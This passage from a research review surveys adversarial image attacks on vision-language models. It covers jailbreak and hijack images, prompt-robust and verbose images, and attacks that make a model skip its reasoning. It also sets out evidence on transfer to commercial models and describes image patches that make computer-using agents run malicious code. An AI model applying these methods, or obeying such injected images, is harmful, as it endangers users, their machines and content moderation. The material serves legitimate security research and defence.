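With the original panda, the model complied with 49% of the requests for disinformation and 50% of those about violence and crime. An adversarial image with a budget of 16 raised these figures to 59% and 80%, and one with no limit on the changes raised them to 91% and 84%. The 66 sentences were about neither subject, so the image had weakened the model's refusals in general, which makes it a universal attack. MiniGPT-4 refused little even without the attack. A version of LLaVA built on the more strongly trained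 Llama 2 produced toxic continuations for 9% of a set of provocative texts without an attack and 52% with one.

Qi and colleagues also ran the attack with 32 adversarial text tokens instead of an image, to match the 32 token positions an image takes up in MiniGPT-4. The text attack needed about 12 times as much computation and did worse than the unrestricted image in every category. They warn that better text optimisers may narrow the gap, since there is no proof that image attacks must be easier.

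Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, let the desired text depend on the prompt, which turns a fixed output into a behaviour. On LLaVA with Llama 2, they produced four behaviours, each with a success rate above 80%:

- writing a fixed sentence whatever the user asks
- copying the user's private text into a command that would email it to the attacker
- complying with harmful requests, the only jailbreak among the four
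- treating a false statement as true

To make the model accept a false statement, the researchers put a written instruction before each prompt and recorded the probabilities the model gave to every token. They then optimised an image to reproduce those probabilities without the instruction. An image can therefore have the effect of a hidden written prompt. Images also outperformed GCG, then the strongest text attack, on the same model.

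### One image for many questions

An adversarial image optimised for one question often fails when the user asks a different one. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked for images that keep working when the prompt changes. All four authors were in the Torr Vision Group.

They altered photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with a budget of 16 to make a VLM answer "unknown" to every prompt. Only an exact match counted as success. The test prompts asked the model to answer questions about the picture, classify it or write a caption. On OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters, images optimised for a single prompt succeeded in 22% of tests. Optimising for ten prompts together raised this to 62%, but using 100 brought no further gain.

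Their method, CroPA, makes the prompts harder during the optimisation. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector before processing it. CroPA adds a change $\delta_t$ to these vectors and chooses it to make the target text $T$ less likely, while the change to the image, $\delta_v$, makes it more likely:

$$\min_{\delta_v} \; \max_{\delta_t} \; L\big(f(x_v+\delta_v,\; x_t+\delta_t),\; T\big)$$

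Here $x_v$ is the image and $x_t$ is the prompt. CroPA updates the image at every step but the prompt vectors only at every $N$th step, because updating them together can prevent the optimisation from converging. At test time the prompts are ordinary text. Adversarial training makes a network robust to altered images, and CroPA uses the same structure to make an image robust to altered prompts.

The next table gives the ASR averaged over all types of prompt. "Plain" means optimising the image for the prompts as written.

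| Prompts used to make the image | OpenFlamingo: plain / CroPA | BLIP-2: plain / CroPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% / 44% | 34% / 60% |
| 10 | 62% / 74% | 71% / 86% |
| 100 | 60% / 77% | 69% / 92% |

Luo and colleagues suggest that CroPA reaches regions of the embedding space that no list of written prompts could cover. When they converted the altered prompt vectors back to the nearest tokens, they always got the original words, so the altered prompts lie between the points that real words occupy.

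The averages hide large differences between tasks. With ten prompts, CroPA succeeded on 98% of questions written for the particular picture but on only 34% of requests for a caption, where a one-word answer is least natural. Lowering the budget from 16 to 8 cut CroPA's average on OpenFlamingo to 45%, only six points above the plain method. Success also varied with the target, from 87% of tests for "metaphor" to 55% for "not sure", and neither the target's length nor its meaning explains the difference.

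The researchers also used "suicide", "kidnap" and "bomb" as targets, with success rates of 84% to 90%. They describe the attack as related to jailbreaks. The attack shows that an image can stop the model from giving any useful answer about it, but a model that answers "bomb" to a question about a street scene hasn't given anyone harmful help.

Luo and colleagues propose that people could protect their privacy by altering their own photographs so that a VLM answers "unknown" to questions about their address or gender. However, the attack needs the model's weights, and images made for BLIP-2 worked on the related InstructBLIP in only 8% of tests. On models with very different designs, the rate was close to zero. An altered photograph would therefore be protected only against the model its owner had optimised it for.

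Altering the prompts may not be necessary. Bailey and colleagues optimised their fixed-sentence images over 52,000 ordinary instructions, tested them on 1,000 new ones, and reached 100% exact matches in the best setting. This seems to conflict with the Oxford finding that adding more prompts stops helping after about ten, but the model, target and budgets were different, and each of Bailey's images could take up to 12 hours to optimise on a graphics card. CroPA may mainly reduce the number of prompts and the computation needed. On OpenFlamingo, it passed a 60% success rate after 500 steps, while the plain method needed more than 1,000.

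### Answers that go on too long

An attacker may want a model to write longer answers, regardless of their content. A language model keeps writing until it produces a marker that ends the text or reaches a limit set by the operator, and each token takes time and electricity. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that time and electricity use rise roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, and they optimised images to make answers longer. Kuofeng Gao led the work at Tsinghua University in China, with Gu and Torr as Oxford co-authors.

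Their attack has no target text, so it replaces the objective above with three others. For an answer of $N$ tokens, let $p_i$ be the model's probabilities for the $i$th token and $g_i$ its hidden state, the vector that represents that token inside the model. The attack minimises a weighted sum of

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(\text{end}), \qquad L_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, U), \qquad L_3 = -\big\|[g_1; \dots; g_N]\big\|_*.$$

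$L_1$ is the average probability of the end marker. Lowering it isn't enough on its own, because if the model writes its usual caption, the end marker becomes very likely again once the caption is complete. The attack therefore also has to push the model away from that caption. $L_2$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Lowering it makes the model less certain of each next word. $L_3$ uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is larger when the hidden states point in many different directions. Lowering $L_3$ raises this norm and makes the tokens more varied.

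On BLIP-2, the three objectives produced answers averaging 119, 140 and 104 tokens when used separately, and 227 when used together. Without an attack, answers averaged 9 tokens. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

Gao and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 MS-COCO photographs with a budget of 8 and a limit of 512 tokens. The table shows averages for original and altered photographs.

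| Model | Answer length (tokens) | Delay (seconds) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 → 319 | 0.2 → 5.1 | 10 → 407 |
| BLIP-2 | 9 → 227 | 0.4 → 8.0 | 16 → 322 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 → 140 | 3.0 → 6.2 | 152 → 316 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 → 321 | 10.4 → 67.1 | 330 → 2,113 |

The paper's headline figure is that answers became 7.87 times longer. This is the ratio of the averages over all four models, and only MiniGPT-4 came close to it, at about seven times. BLIP's answers became 32 times longer and InstructBLIP's only about twice as long. Individual results also varied widely, as the altered images tended to produce either very long or very short answers. Some of the short ones were apologies for being unable to describe the picture.

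The long answers were mostly wrong or padded. In BLIP's captions, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture rose from 11% to 80%. Making a model write long answers is more like a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until it stops responding. It is not a jailbreak, because the text was generally harmless.

The attack takes a lot of time and energy to prepare. Making one image for BLIP-2 took 442 seconds and 67,231 joules, while the victim used about 305 joules more to process it than to process an ordinary image. An attacker would have to send it about 220 times before the victim's extra energy use exceeded the energy used to make it. Gao and colleagues suggest sending many copies of the same image at once, but a service could look for such repetition.

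Lowering the maximum answer length also reduces the damage. With limits of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, the attacked answers from BLIP-2 averaged 62, 109, 227 and 418 tokens, a little under half the limit. Gao and colleagues reject a low limit because some users want long answers. If the same proportion held for models that may write tens of thousands of tokens, a single image could cause far longer answers. Their experiments did not test limits above 1,024 tokens.

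The main results require the model's weights. Images made for one model also lengthened the answers of others, usually by less.

### Does step-by-step reasoning protect a model?

Longer answers can also help the defender if the extra text is chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers. An attacker who wants a wrong answer may then have to corrupt those steps as well. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested this on multiple-choice questions about pictures. Most of its authors worked in Munich, and Torr and Gu were the Oxford co-authors.

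The questions came from A-OKVQA, which tests common sense about a scene, and ScienceQA, which draws on school science. The attacker had the model's weights and a budget of 16, but could not change the question. The researchers compared three attacks:

- The answer attack increases the error on the letter of the correct option and ignores the reasoning.
- The rationale attack does the same, and also pushes the written reasoning away from what the model would write for the original image.
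- The stop-reasoning attack makes the model begin with the words of a final answer, so that it skips the reasoning, and increases the error on the correct letter.

The stop-reasoning attack combines the two kinds of objective seen so far. It raises the probability of a chosen text, the answer template, and lowers that of the correct label:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{output},\, \text{template}) \;+\; \mathrm{CE}(\text{chosen letter},\, \text{correct letter})$$

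CE is the cross-entropy, an error that grows as the model gives the stated text a lower probability.

The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly. The test used only questions the model got right when it reasoned about the original image, so accuracy with reasoning and no attack is 100% by construction.

| Model and questions | No reasoning: original / attacked image | Reasoning: answer attack | Reasoning: rationale attack | Reasoning: stop-reasoning attack |
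|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 7B, A-OKVQA | 61.4% / 0.8% | 16.1% | 29.1% | 2.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 7B, ScienceQA | 66.3% / 1.2% | 31.5% | 44.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 34.8% / 3.5% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 34.6% / 3.7% | 34.7% | 28.9% | 20.0% |
| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 92.2% / 0.7% | 36.2% | 21.9% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 83.2% / 1.1% | 57.0% | 49.3% | 22.4% |

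Reasoning helped against the answer attack, but the researchers' choice of questions exaggerates the benefit. OpenFlamingo's accuracy on A-OKVQA fell from 34.8% to 3.5% without reasoning and from 100% to 11.1% with it, so it kept about a tenth of its accuracy in both cases. LLaVA's gain is much harder to explain by the choice of questions, because it answered 92% of the same questions correctly without reasoning.

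Where reasoning did help, the written steps seem to be the cause. When the answer attack succeeded, the reasoning had also changed in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, even though the attack didn't target it. Wang and colleagues then read 100 examples per model under the rationale attack. Successful attacks had usually changed the words the answer depended on, such as the name of the object, while failed ones had often changed only incidental details. The rationale attack rewards any change to the reasoning, including changes that don't affect the answer, which explains why it sometimes did worse than the simpler answer attack.

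Skipping the reasoning removes the need to find the right words, and the stop-reasoning attack lowered accuracy the most in every row, though sometimes by a small margin. On ScienceQA, a larger MiniGPT-4 with 13 billion parameters kept 30.9% accuracy under the stop-reasoning attack and 33.8% under the answer attack. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong option from MiniGPT-4 on A-OKVQA, the stop-reasoning attack succeeded in 63% of cases and the answer attack in 61%.

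Wang and colleagues found that rejecting any answer that comes without reasoning raises many false alarms, because simple pictures don't require any reasoning. Reasoning also gave almost no protection on simple tasks. When the models only had to name the class of an ImageNet picture, the answer attack reduced accuracy to between 1% and 4% even with reasoning.

All these accuracies are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. Each run had at most 200 steps, compared with 1,000 for the verbose images and 5,000 for the jailbreaks by Qi and colleagues. Generating a new answer at every step would have taken too long, so the researchers computed gradients on an earlier answer and refreshed it every ten steps. This weakens the attack most against reasoning, because the reasoning that the model would write changes as the image changes, and the gradient is then for text the model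 would no longer produce. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from a weak attack, as it did with several image defences.

None of these failures is a jailbreak, since the questions were harmless and the model only answered them wrongly. The result is also hard to extend to current reasoning models. MiniGPT-4 and OpenFlamingo reasoned because they were prompted to, and LLaVA did so only after extra fine-tuning. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Such a model may be less likely to skip straight to an answer, but it also writes more text that an attacker could corrupt or prolong. The 2024 experiments can't show which effect is larger.

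## Do adversarial images work on models they were not made for?

Adversarial images that change how a vision-language model describes them now transfer well to commercial models. Images that get past a model's refusals mostly don't transfer, although one attack from 2026 had partial success.

Earlier results with image classifiers gave reason to expect more transfer. An adversarial image made for one classifier often fools another, and Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) reproduced this effect in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* with ten networks trained on CIFAR-10. They optimised a single perturbation that made a network assign 20 pictures of one class to a specific different class. It worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they had not used to make it. This was an easy test, because the ten networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their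 random seed.

Text jailbreaks can transfer too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used GCG to optimise strings on open models, and the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. A VLM joins an image encoder to a language model, so it seemed likely to share the weaknesses of both.

### The GPT-4V tests

Chen and colleagues tried 29 textual and three visual jailbreak methods on 11 models, six of them VLMs. Two of the visual methods, VisualAdv (Qi and colleagues) and ImageHijacks (Bailey and colleagues), optimise an image. Chen and colleagues made these images on MiniGPT-4 and showed them to the other models with the harmful questions. The third visual method, FigStep, uses no gradients. It puts the harmful request into the picture as written words and pairs it with harmless text.

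The table gives the share of the 1,445 questions that received an answer that LLaMA-Guard judged harmful. The optimised images had a budget of 32.

| Model tested | No attack | VisualAdv | ImageHijacks | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (attacked directly) | 9.7% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 17.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| Fuyu | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 34.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 14.5% |
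| CogVLM | 7.0% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4V | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The optimised images more than tripled the share of harmful answers from MiniGPT-4. They changed that share by less than three percentage points on every other model, and both attacks produced a smaller share on Fuyu than no attack did. LLaVA 1.5 and CogVLM were built on the same language model as MiniGPT-4, Vicuna, so sharing a language model was not enough for the attacks to transfer.

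Strengthening the attack on MiniGPT-4 didn't help it transfer to other models either. With no limit on changes to the image, ImageHijacks reached 52% on MiniGPT-4, but its results on the other models changed by less than one point.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the images failed on GPT-4V mainly because the harmful question stayed in plain text, where the model could recognise it. This is probably only part of the explanation, because FigStep removes the harmful words from the text and GPT-4V still refused almost every time. The plain text also does not explain the failures on LLaVA 1.5 and Fuyu, which answered some of the same plain questions without any attack.

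Text attacks also had little effect on OpenAI's text-only GPT-4. Its share of harmful answers was 0.7% without an attack, 2.4% with the best GCG string and 5.1% with the best handwritten prompt. Between small open models, text attacks transferred much better than image attacks. A GCG string made on Guanaco raised Vicuna's share of harmful answers from 11% to 36%.

The paper's setup paragraph appears to swap the names of the two OpenAI models, calling the image-reading one GPT-4 and the text-only one GPT-4V. The appendix lists which one accepts images, and the results make sense only if "GPT-4V" refers to the image-reading model.

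These tests used one small surrogate model and two attacks not designed to transfer, so they did not show whether a more determined attacker would do better.

### More than 40 open models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues made a much larger attempt in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They came from Stanford, Anthropic and several other institutions, and none belonged to the Oxford group. Two of them, Luke Bailey and Scott Emmons, had co-written *Image Hijacks*, so they had no obvious reason to want image attacks to fail.

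The researchers attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built by combining six language models with three kinds of image encoder. Each attack optimised one image for a set of harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus, a language model, then scored the answers to new requests for harmfulness and usefulness.

Every image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model inside had received safety training. No image made on a single VLM transferred to any other. Transfer failed even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model, regardless of which set of requests the researchers used or whether the image started as a photograph or as noise.

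Optimising an adversarial image against several classifiers at once often makes it transfer better to others. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore optimised images against three different groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many optimisation steps as jailbreaking one, which suggests that so many images can jailbreak each model that one that works on all eight is almost as easy to find.

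Schaeffer and colleagues cite the GPT-4V tests as separate confirmation that Qi's and Bailey's attacks transfer poorly. The GPT-4V tests and Schaeffer's study used different models, images and judges, so their agreement is some evidence of poor transfer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a contrary result from Niu and colleagues, who had reported in 2024 that images made on three versions of MiniGPT-4 jailbroke other open VLMs. Niu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and they did not report how often the models complied without the image. The rate they gave for LLaVA, about 25%, was close to what Schaeffer and colleagues saw in their own models with no attack. LLaVA also gave nearly the same answer to one of the published examples of a successful jailbreak when Schaeffer and colleagues left the image out.

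Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that transferable attacks don't exist. They tested only open models and lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

### How similar do the models have to be?

Having failed with ordinary pairs of models, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for pairs close enough for an image to transfer. They started from one VLM and changed a single detail of its training at a time:

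- When they added training data, the image transferred in part. The harmfulness score of the new models rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model.
- When they trained the same model for longer on the same data, transfer faded. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score under attack was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.
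- When they trained the connecting layer alone before training it together with the language model, the image did not transfer at all.

An image made by attacking eight near-copies of a target at once worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack, except when the target was the model whose connecting layer had been trained separately. An outsider rarely has eight near-copies of a closed commercial model. The risk is greater when a company builds its product by fine-tuning a public model, because the attacker can make the image using the public model.

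In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked robot-control models, which turn a camera picture and a written instruction into movements, with a plainly visible patch covering 5% of the picture. They optimised the patch on a version of OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it in a simulator on a faster model that other researchers had derived from OpenVLA. The patch reduced the share of tasks the derived model completed from 98.25% to 5.75%. On four other derived models, each fine-tuned for a separate group of tasks, the average fell from 97% to 43.5%.

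The same patch had far less effect on $\pi_0$, which has a different design and different training data. It lowered $\pi_0$'s success rate from 92% to 86%, and a patch optimised on an OpenVLA version trained on real robot recordings lowered it to 83.5%. Random noise lowered the original OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 71.7%, so some of the drop on $\pi_0$ may come simply from having a patch in view. The attack made the robots fail at ordinary tasks and did not test refusals, but its transfer also depended on similarity between models.

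### Why jailbreak images fail to transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is the layer connecting the image encoder to the language model. Training that layer differently was enough to stop transfer between two models that started out identical. Each VLM may therefore learn its own way of converting images for its language model, and a jailbreak image may exploit details specific to that conversion.

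The other explanation is that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. A GCG string of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 160,000, has about $10^{104}$ possible values. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the number of possible values has about 1.9 million digits. With so many possible images, plenty will work on one model for reasons specific to that model. This would also explain why eight models were as easy to break as one. But attacks on image classifiers also have a lot of freedom, and many of them transfer, so the number of possible images can't be the full explanation.

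Gupta and colleagues, who include Schaeffer, developed the idea about the connecting layer into a general account. They distinguish attacks on the input that all models share from attacks on a model's representation, the vectors it computes internally. Suppose a model turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

A second model can compute exactly the same outputs from rotated vectors, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, if it also rotates its weights to $Q^\top w$. Any change to $x$ then affects both models equally. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation, the first model's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by

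$$w \cdot (Q\delta).$$

For a random rotation $Q$, the change in the second model is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder it. This change is typically about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large as the change in the first model, where $H$ is the number of entries in each vector. When $H$ is 4,096, a common size for models with 7 billion parameters, the ratio is about 1%.

Experiments on real networks agreed with this. When Gupta and colleagues perturbed the internal vectors of their image classifiers instead of the pictures, the attacks worked on the network they were made for but seldom on the others. They found the same with language models when they replaced the attacker's text with freely optimised vectors. The optimised vectors did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, which differed only in fine-tuning and had internal vectors that pointed in nearly the same directions.

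The account needs an extra step to cover pictures, because pixels are also an input that models share. Gupta and colleagues argue that because a VLM's language model learned from text, a picture affects it more like a disturbance of its internal vectors than like ordinary input. They compared several VLMs and found that no two had similar picture vectors just after the connecting layer. When they skipped that layer and directly optimised the vectors entering the language model, the attack transferred. This supports the idea that the connecting layer is why image attacks fail to transfer, but the attack isn't practical, because users can send a commercial model a picture but not internal vectors.

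They also optimised text strings against two VLMs at a time and tested the strings on 14 others. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and was often higher on models that shared the same language model. The VLMs that had resisted transferred images were therefore vulnerable to transferred text.

The account is limited because real models differ by more than a rotation, and the experiments covered only VLMs with a separate connecting layer, not those trained on pictures and text together from the start. The account also implies that attacks should transfer more easily if the internal representations of large models become more alike as the models grow, as some researchers think they do.

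### Changing what a model reports seeing

Other researchers have reported high transfer rates to commercial models, but mostly for images that make a model describe something that isn't there, such as a street market in a photograph of a dog. These attacks are not jailbreaks, and counting them together with jailbreaks makes jailbreak images seem far more transferable than they are.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), by Zhaoyi Li and colleagues, claims in its full title a success rate of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested that attack on ten newer commercial models and measured an average success rate of 36.2%. Their own attack averaged 77.1%, ranging from 62% to 86%. This gap between the two results for Li's attack doesn't prove that models have become more robust, because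 the two papers tested different models and may have scored success differently.

Neither attack needs a complete VLM as its surrogate. Nie and colleagues use three versions of CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with captions. They alter a photograph, within a budget of 16, so that CLIP represents it more like a chosen target picture and that picture's caption. They compare the pictures at several of CLIP's late layers, whereas earlier attacks used only the final layer. This makes the attack less dependent on the peculiarities of one encoder.

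To score an attempt, the commercial model describes both the altered photograph and the target picture, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.5 counts as a success, which is a fairly loose standard, and the average similarity was 0.65. On six of the models, the attack success rate was 81% at a budget of 16 but 48% at 8. Some of the attacked models seem to have been smaller members of their families, since the references for Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 are to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

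Still, altering the pictures cut the six models' accuracy on questions about them from 60.7% to 16.1%. Nie and colleagues also asked two models to act as moderators and flag unsafe images. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the originals but 9.1% of the altered versions, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. This is a safety failure even though the models followed their instructions, because they misread the pictures.

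Earlier experiments with MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA left open whether longer reasoning would protect newer models. It does not seem to give reliable protection against this kind of attack, which succeeded on 64% of images when GPT-5.5 answered directly and on 70% when it reasoned at high effort.

A likely reason these images transfer when jailbreak images don't is that image encoders trained on similar pictures and captions learn to represent what a picture shows in similar ways. Nie and colleagues measured considerable similarity between the late layers of CLIP and those of the encoders in two open VLMs. If CLIP represents an image as a street market, other encoders may therefore do so too. There may be no comparable similarity in which images make different language models drop their refusals.

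### A jailbreak image that partly transfers

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, did attack refusals. They used one open model, Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, to make a single image meant to work with any harmful request. They think earlier images failed on other models because the optimiser fitted them too closely to the model used to make them. Their method, UltraBreak, therefore requires the image to keep working when it is rotated, moved or resized, and requires neighbouring pixels to be similar. It also rewards any answer close in meaning to the desired one, instead of one exact wording.

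The attack adds a short written instruction to each request, so part of its success comes from the text. The next table separates the effect of the text from that of the image, using requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. The last column is the average for Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V. It leaves out LLaVA 1.6, which complied with 91% of the requests without the image.

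| Version of the attack | Surrogate | Three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 10% | 4% |
| With an image, no restrictions | 63% | 13% |
| With a restricted image, exact wording | 58% | 24% |
| Full method | 73% | 46% |

An unrestricted image did well on the surrogate and poorly on other models, which matches what Schaeffer and colleagues found. They had also predicted that transfer might need better constraints, and restricting the image did help. An image from a rival attack that Cui and colleagues tested overfit badly. On another set of requests, it reached 98% on the surrogate but averaged 20% on the other open models, half their rate with no attack.

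The evidence is weaker for commercial models:

| Commercial model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| Average | 20% | 32% |

All three are small, inexpensive models. Cui and colleagues also found that their images worked better on smaller targets, so larger commercial models may be harder to attack. Partly to avoid being blocked by the companies, they removed the most harmful requests from this test, which helps explain why the models complied so often without an attack. The percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model, which would mean Claude went from three harmful answers to eight. Without a separate result for the written instruction, we also can't tell how much of the 12-point average gain came from the image.

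UltraBreak's image is also conspicuous, because the optimisation has no small perturbation budget and produces patterns that look like letters. Cui and colleagues think these patterns transfer because most VLMs have learned to read text in pictures. If they are right, UltraBreak works partly like FigStep, which transferred best to open models in the GPT-4V tests.

The Oxford group has also tried to make jailbreak images transfer to other models. *FORCE* (2025), which Alasdair Paren, Torr and Bibi co-wrote with researchers from other institutions, proposes doing this by correcting an attack's over-reliance on certain features. Like UltraBreak, it treats poor transfer as a fault in the attack that a better method could reduce.

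### Weak attacks or a real barrier?

The group's project for Coefficient Giving, Improving VLM Attack Transferability, studies this question and runs until June 2027. Bibi and Torr lead it, and Paren, a former postdoctoral researcher in the group, is also involved. Paren said in the University of Oxford's announcement that poor transfer makes image attacks largely infeasible against closed frontier systems for now. The project aims to find out whether transfer is poor because of current attack methods or something more fundamental.

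Weak methods clearly explain much of the poor transfer of attacks that change what a model reports seeing. On the same ten commercial models and with the same budget, Nie and colleagues measured a success rate of 2.1% for an attack published in 2025 and 77.1% for their own. Paren's assessment is therefore too optimistic for this kind of attack, though it still fits the evidence on jailbreaks. UltraBreak shows that better methods help jailbreaks transfer, but jailbreaks failed to transfer between models whose connecting layers were trained differently, which suggests an obstacle in the models themselves.

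Much of the grant will pay for access to commercial models, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not test. A jailbreak image that reliably transferred to large commercial models would show that earlier attacks had been too weak, but another failure would not settle whether such transfer is possible. The researchers also plan to study inaudible sounds that could trigger a voice assistant.

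## Can an image on the screen take over a computer-using agent?

An image on the screen can take over a computer-using agent, but so far only if the attacker has the weights of the agent's vision-language model or of a closely related model. In experiments, such images have made agents run harmful commands and choose the attacker's product in an online shop. Fake pop-ups and other visible tricks don't require the weights, so they are more practical attacks for now.

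### From screenshot to mouse click

A computer-using agent, or OS agent (for "operating system"), carries out a request such as "tidy my inbox" by repeating a short loop. Aichberger and colleagues describe a typical one:

1. The agent takes a screenshot.
2. A screen parser, which is a separate program, finds the buttons, icons, text and pictures. It draws a numbered box around each one and writes a list describing them.
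3. The VLM receives the marked screenshot, resized to fit its input, together with the list, the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and notes on earlier steps.
4. The VLM writes its reasoning, a plan and the next actions in a fixed format.
5. Ordinary software extracts the actions and performs them as mouse clicks, key presses or program launches.

A chatbot's harmful answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but software executes an agent's answer directly. In the agent that Aichberger and colleagues attacked, this software accepted any Python code, so a single answer could contain a complete malicious program.

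### An attacker who controls one picture

Aichberger and colleagues presented the malicious image patch (MIP) attack at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The attacker has the VLM's weights but can't access the victim's computer or change the user's request or the agent's instructions. The attacker can only put a picture where the agent's screenshots will include it, such as in a wallpaper, social media post, advertisement or PDF. The picture looks ordinary, and the user's request is harmless.

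As in earlier attacks that make a VLM produce a chosen text, PGD changes the picture until the VLM writes what the attacker wants, in this case a malicious program. The agent's design adds four constraints:

- The change must stay inside the patch, which filled about a seventh of the screen in the experiments. The attacker doesn't control the other pixels or the 4,000 to 6,000 tokens of text that come with them.
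- Screenshots store whole pixel values, so rounding would erase any fractional change.
- The patch has to keep working after the agent resizes the screenshot.
- The parser gives no gradients, so the optimiser can't work out how a change would affect the parser's boxes. The researchers therefore required that the patch leave those boxes as they were and not overlap any of them. The changes were so small that the parser never drew a new box inside a patch.

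### What the patches achieved

The researchers ran their tests in Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's test environment for agents on Windows. The VLM was usually the 11-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. The patch was either part of a desktop background or the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. The two target programs were a 33-token program that overloads the computer's memory and a 52-token program that opens a pornographic website. An attempt counted as a success only if the VLM reproduced the program exactly.

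Success therefore depends on the VLM's temperature, a setting for how randomly it picks tokens. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the VLM always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, it picks each token with the probability it computed for that token. If every token of the 52-token program had a probability of 99%, the VLM would write the whole program correctly every time at temperature 0, but only 59% of the time at temperature 1.

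The researchers first made each patch for one request and one screenshot, and it always worked on that pair. It worked in 57% to 100% of attempts with other requests on the same screen under greedy decoding, but it never worked on other screenshots.

They then made universal patches by optimising each one for 12 requests and 12 screenshots together. The next table gives the ASR on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots, first with the same parser and then with one they had not used in the optimisation.

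| Setting and program | Same parser: greedy / temperature 1 | New parser: greedy / temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, memory overload | 100% / 89% | 59% / 36% |
| Desktop, website | 100% / 90% | 40% / 24% |
| Social media, memory overload | 100% / 75% | 62% / 29% |
| Social media, website | 100% / 84% | 98% / 71% |

The new screenshots were similar to the old ones. The patch stayed in the same position throughout. The desktop icons moved but never covered it, and the Bluesky feed showed different posts, but the doctored one always came first.

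An agent may also come across a patch in the middle of a task. To test this, the researchers asked the agent to summarise the latest content on Bluesky, which took up to ten steps to reach. They placed the patch on screenshots of the site and kept the agent's notes from those steps in its input. On new screenshots, the agent, using greedy decoding, produced the memory program in 67% of attempts and the website program in 42%.

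Finally, they made one patch for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision: the instruction-tuned models with 11 and 90 billion parameters, and the 11-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning. The patch worked at least 90% of the time on each of them, even at temperature 1, but it failed on the 90-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning.

### Tests by other researchers

A shopping site may show the same product in a different place on each visit, next to different items. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Peking University reimplemented the Oxford method. They tested it on simulated pages from six websites, varying both the position of the doctored image and everything around it. The average attack success rate was between 5.8% and 11.1%, depending on the VLM. This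 is consistent with the Oxford results, which are for patches in a fixed place, but it shows that they don't extend to pages where the image moves. The Oxford results are more relevant to a wallpaper, which doesn't move.

Their own attack, Chameleon, is optimised on many automatically generated pages and draws the model's attention to the doctored image. Its average success rate was between 16.6% and 50.1% on the same four VLMs.

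Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found in *AgentHijack* that a patch's position matters. One patch produced its target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position, but in none of 96 attempts at eight positions around it.

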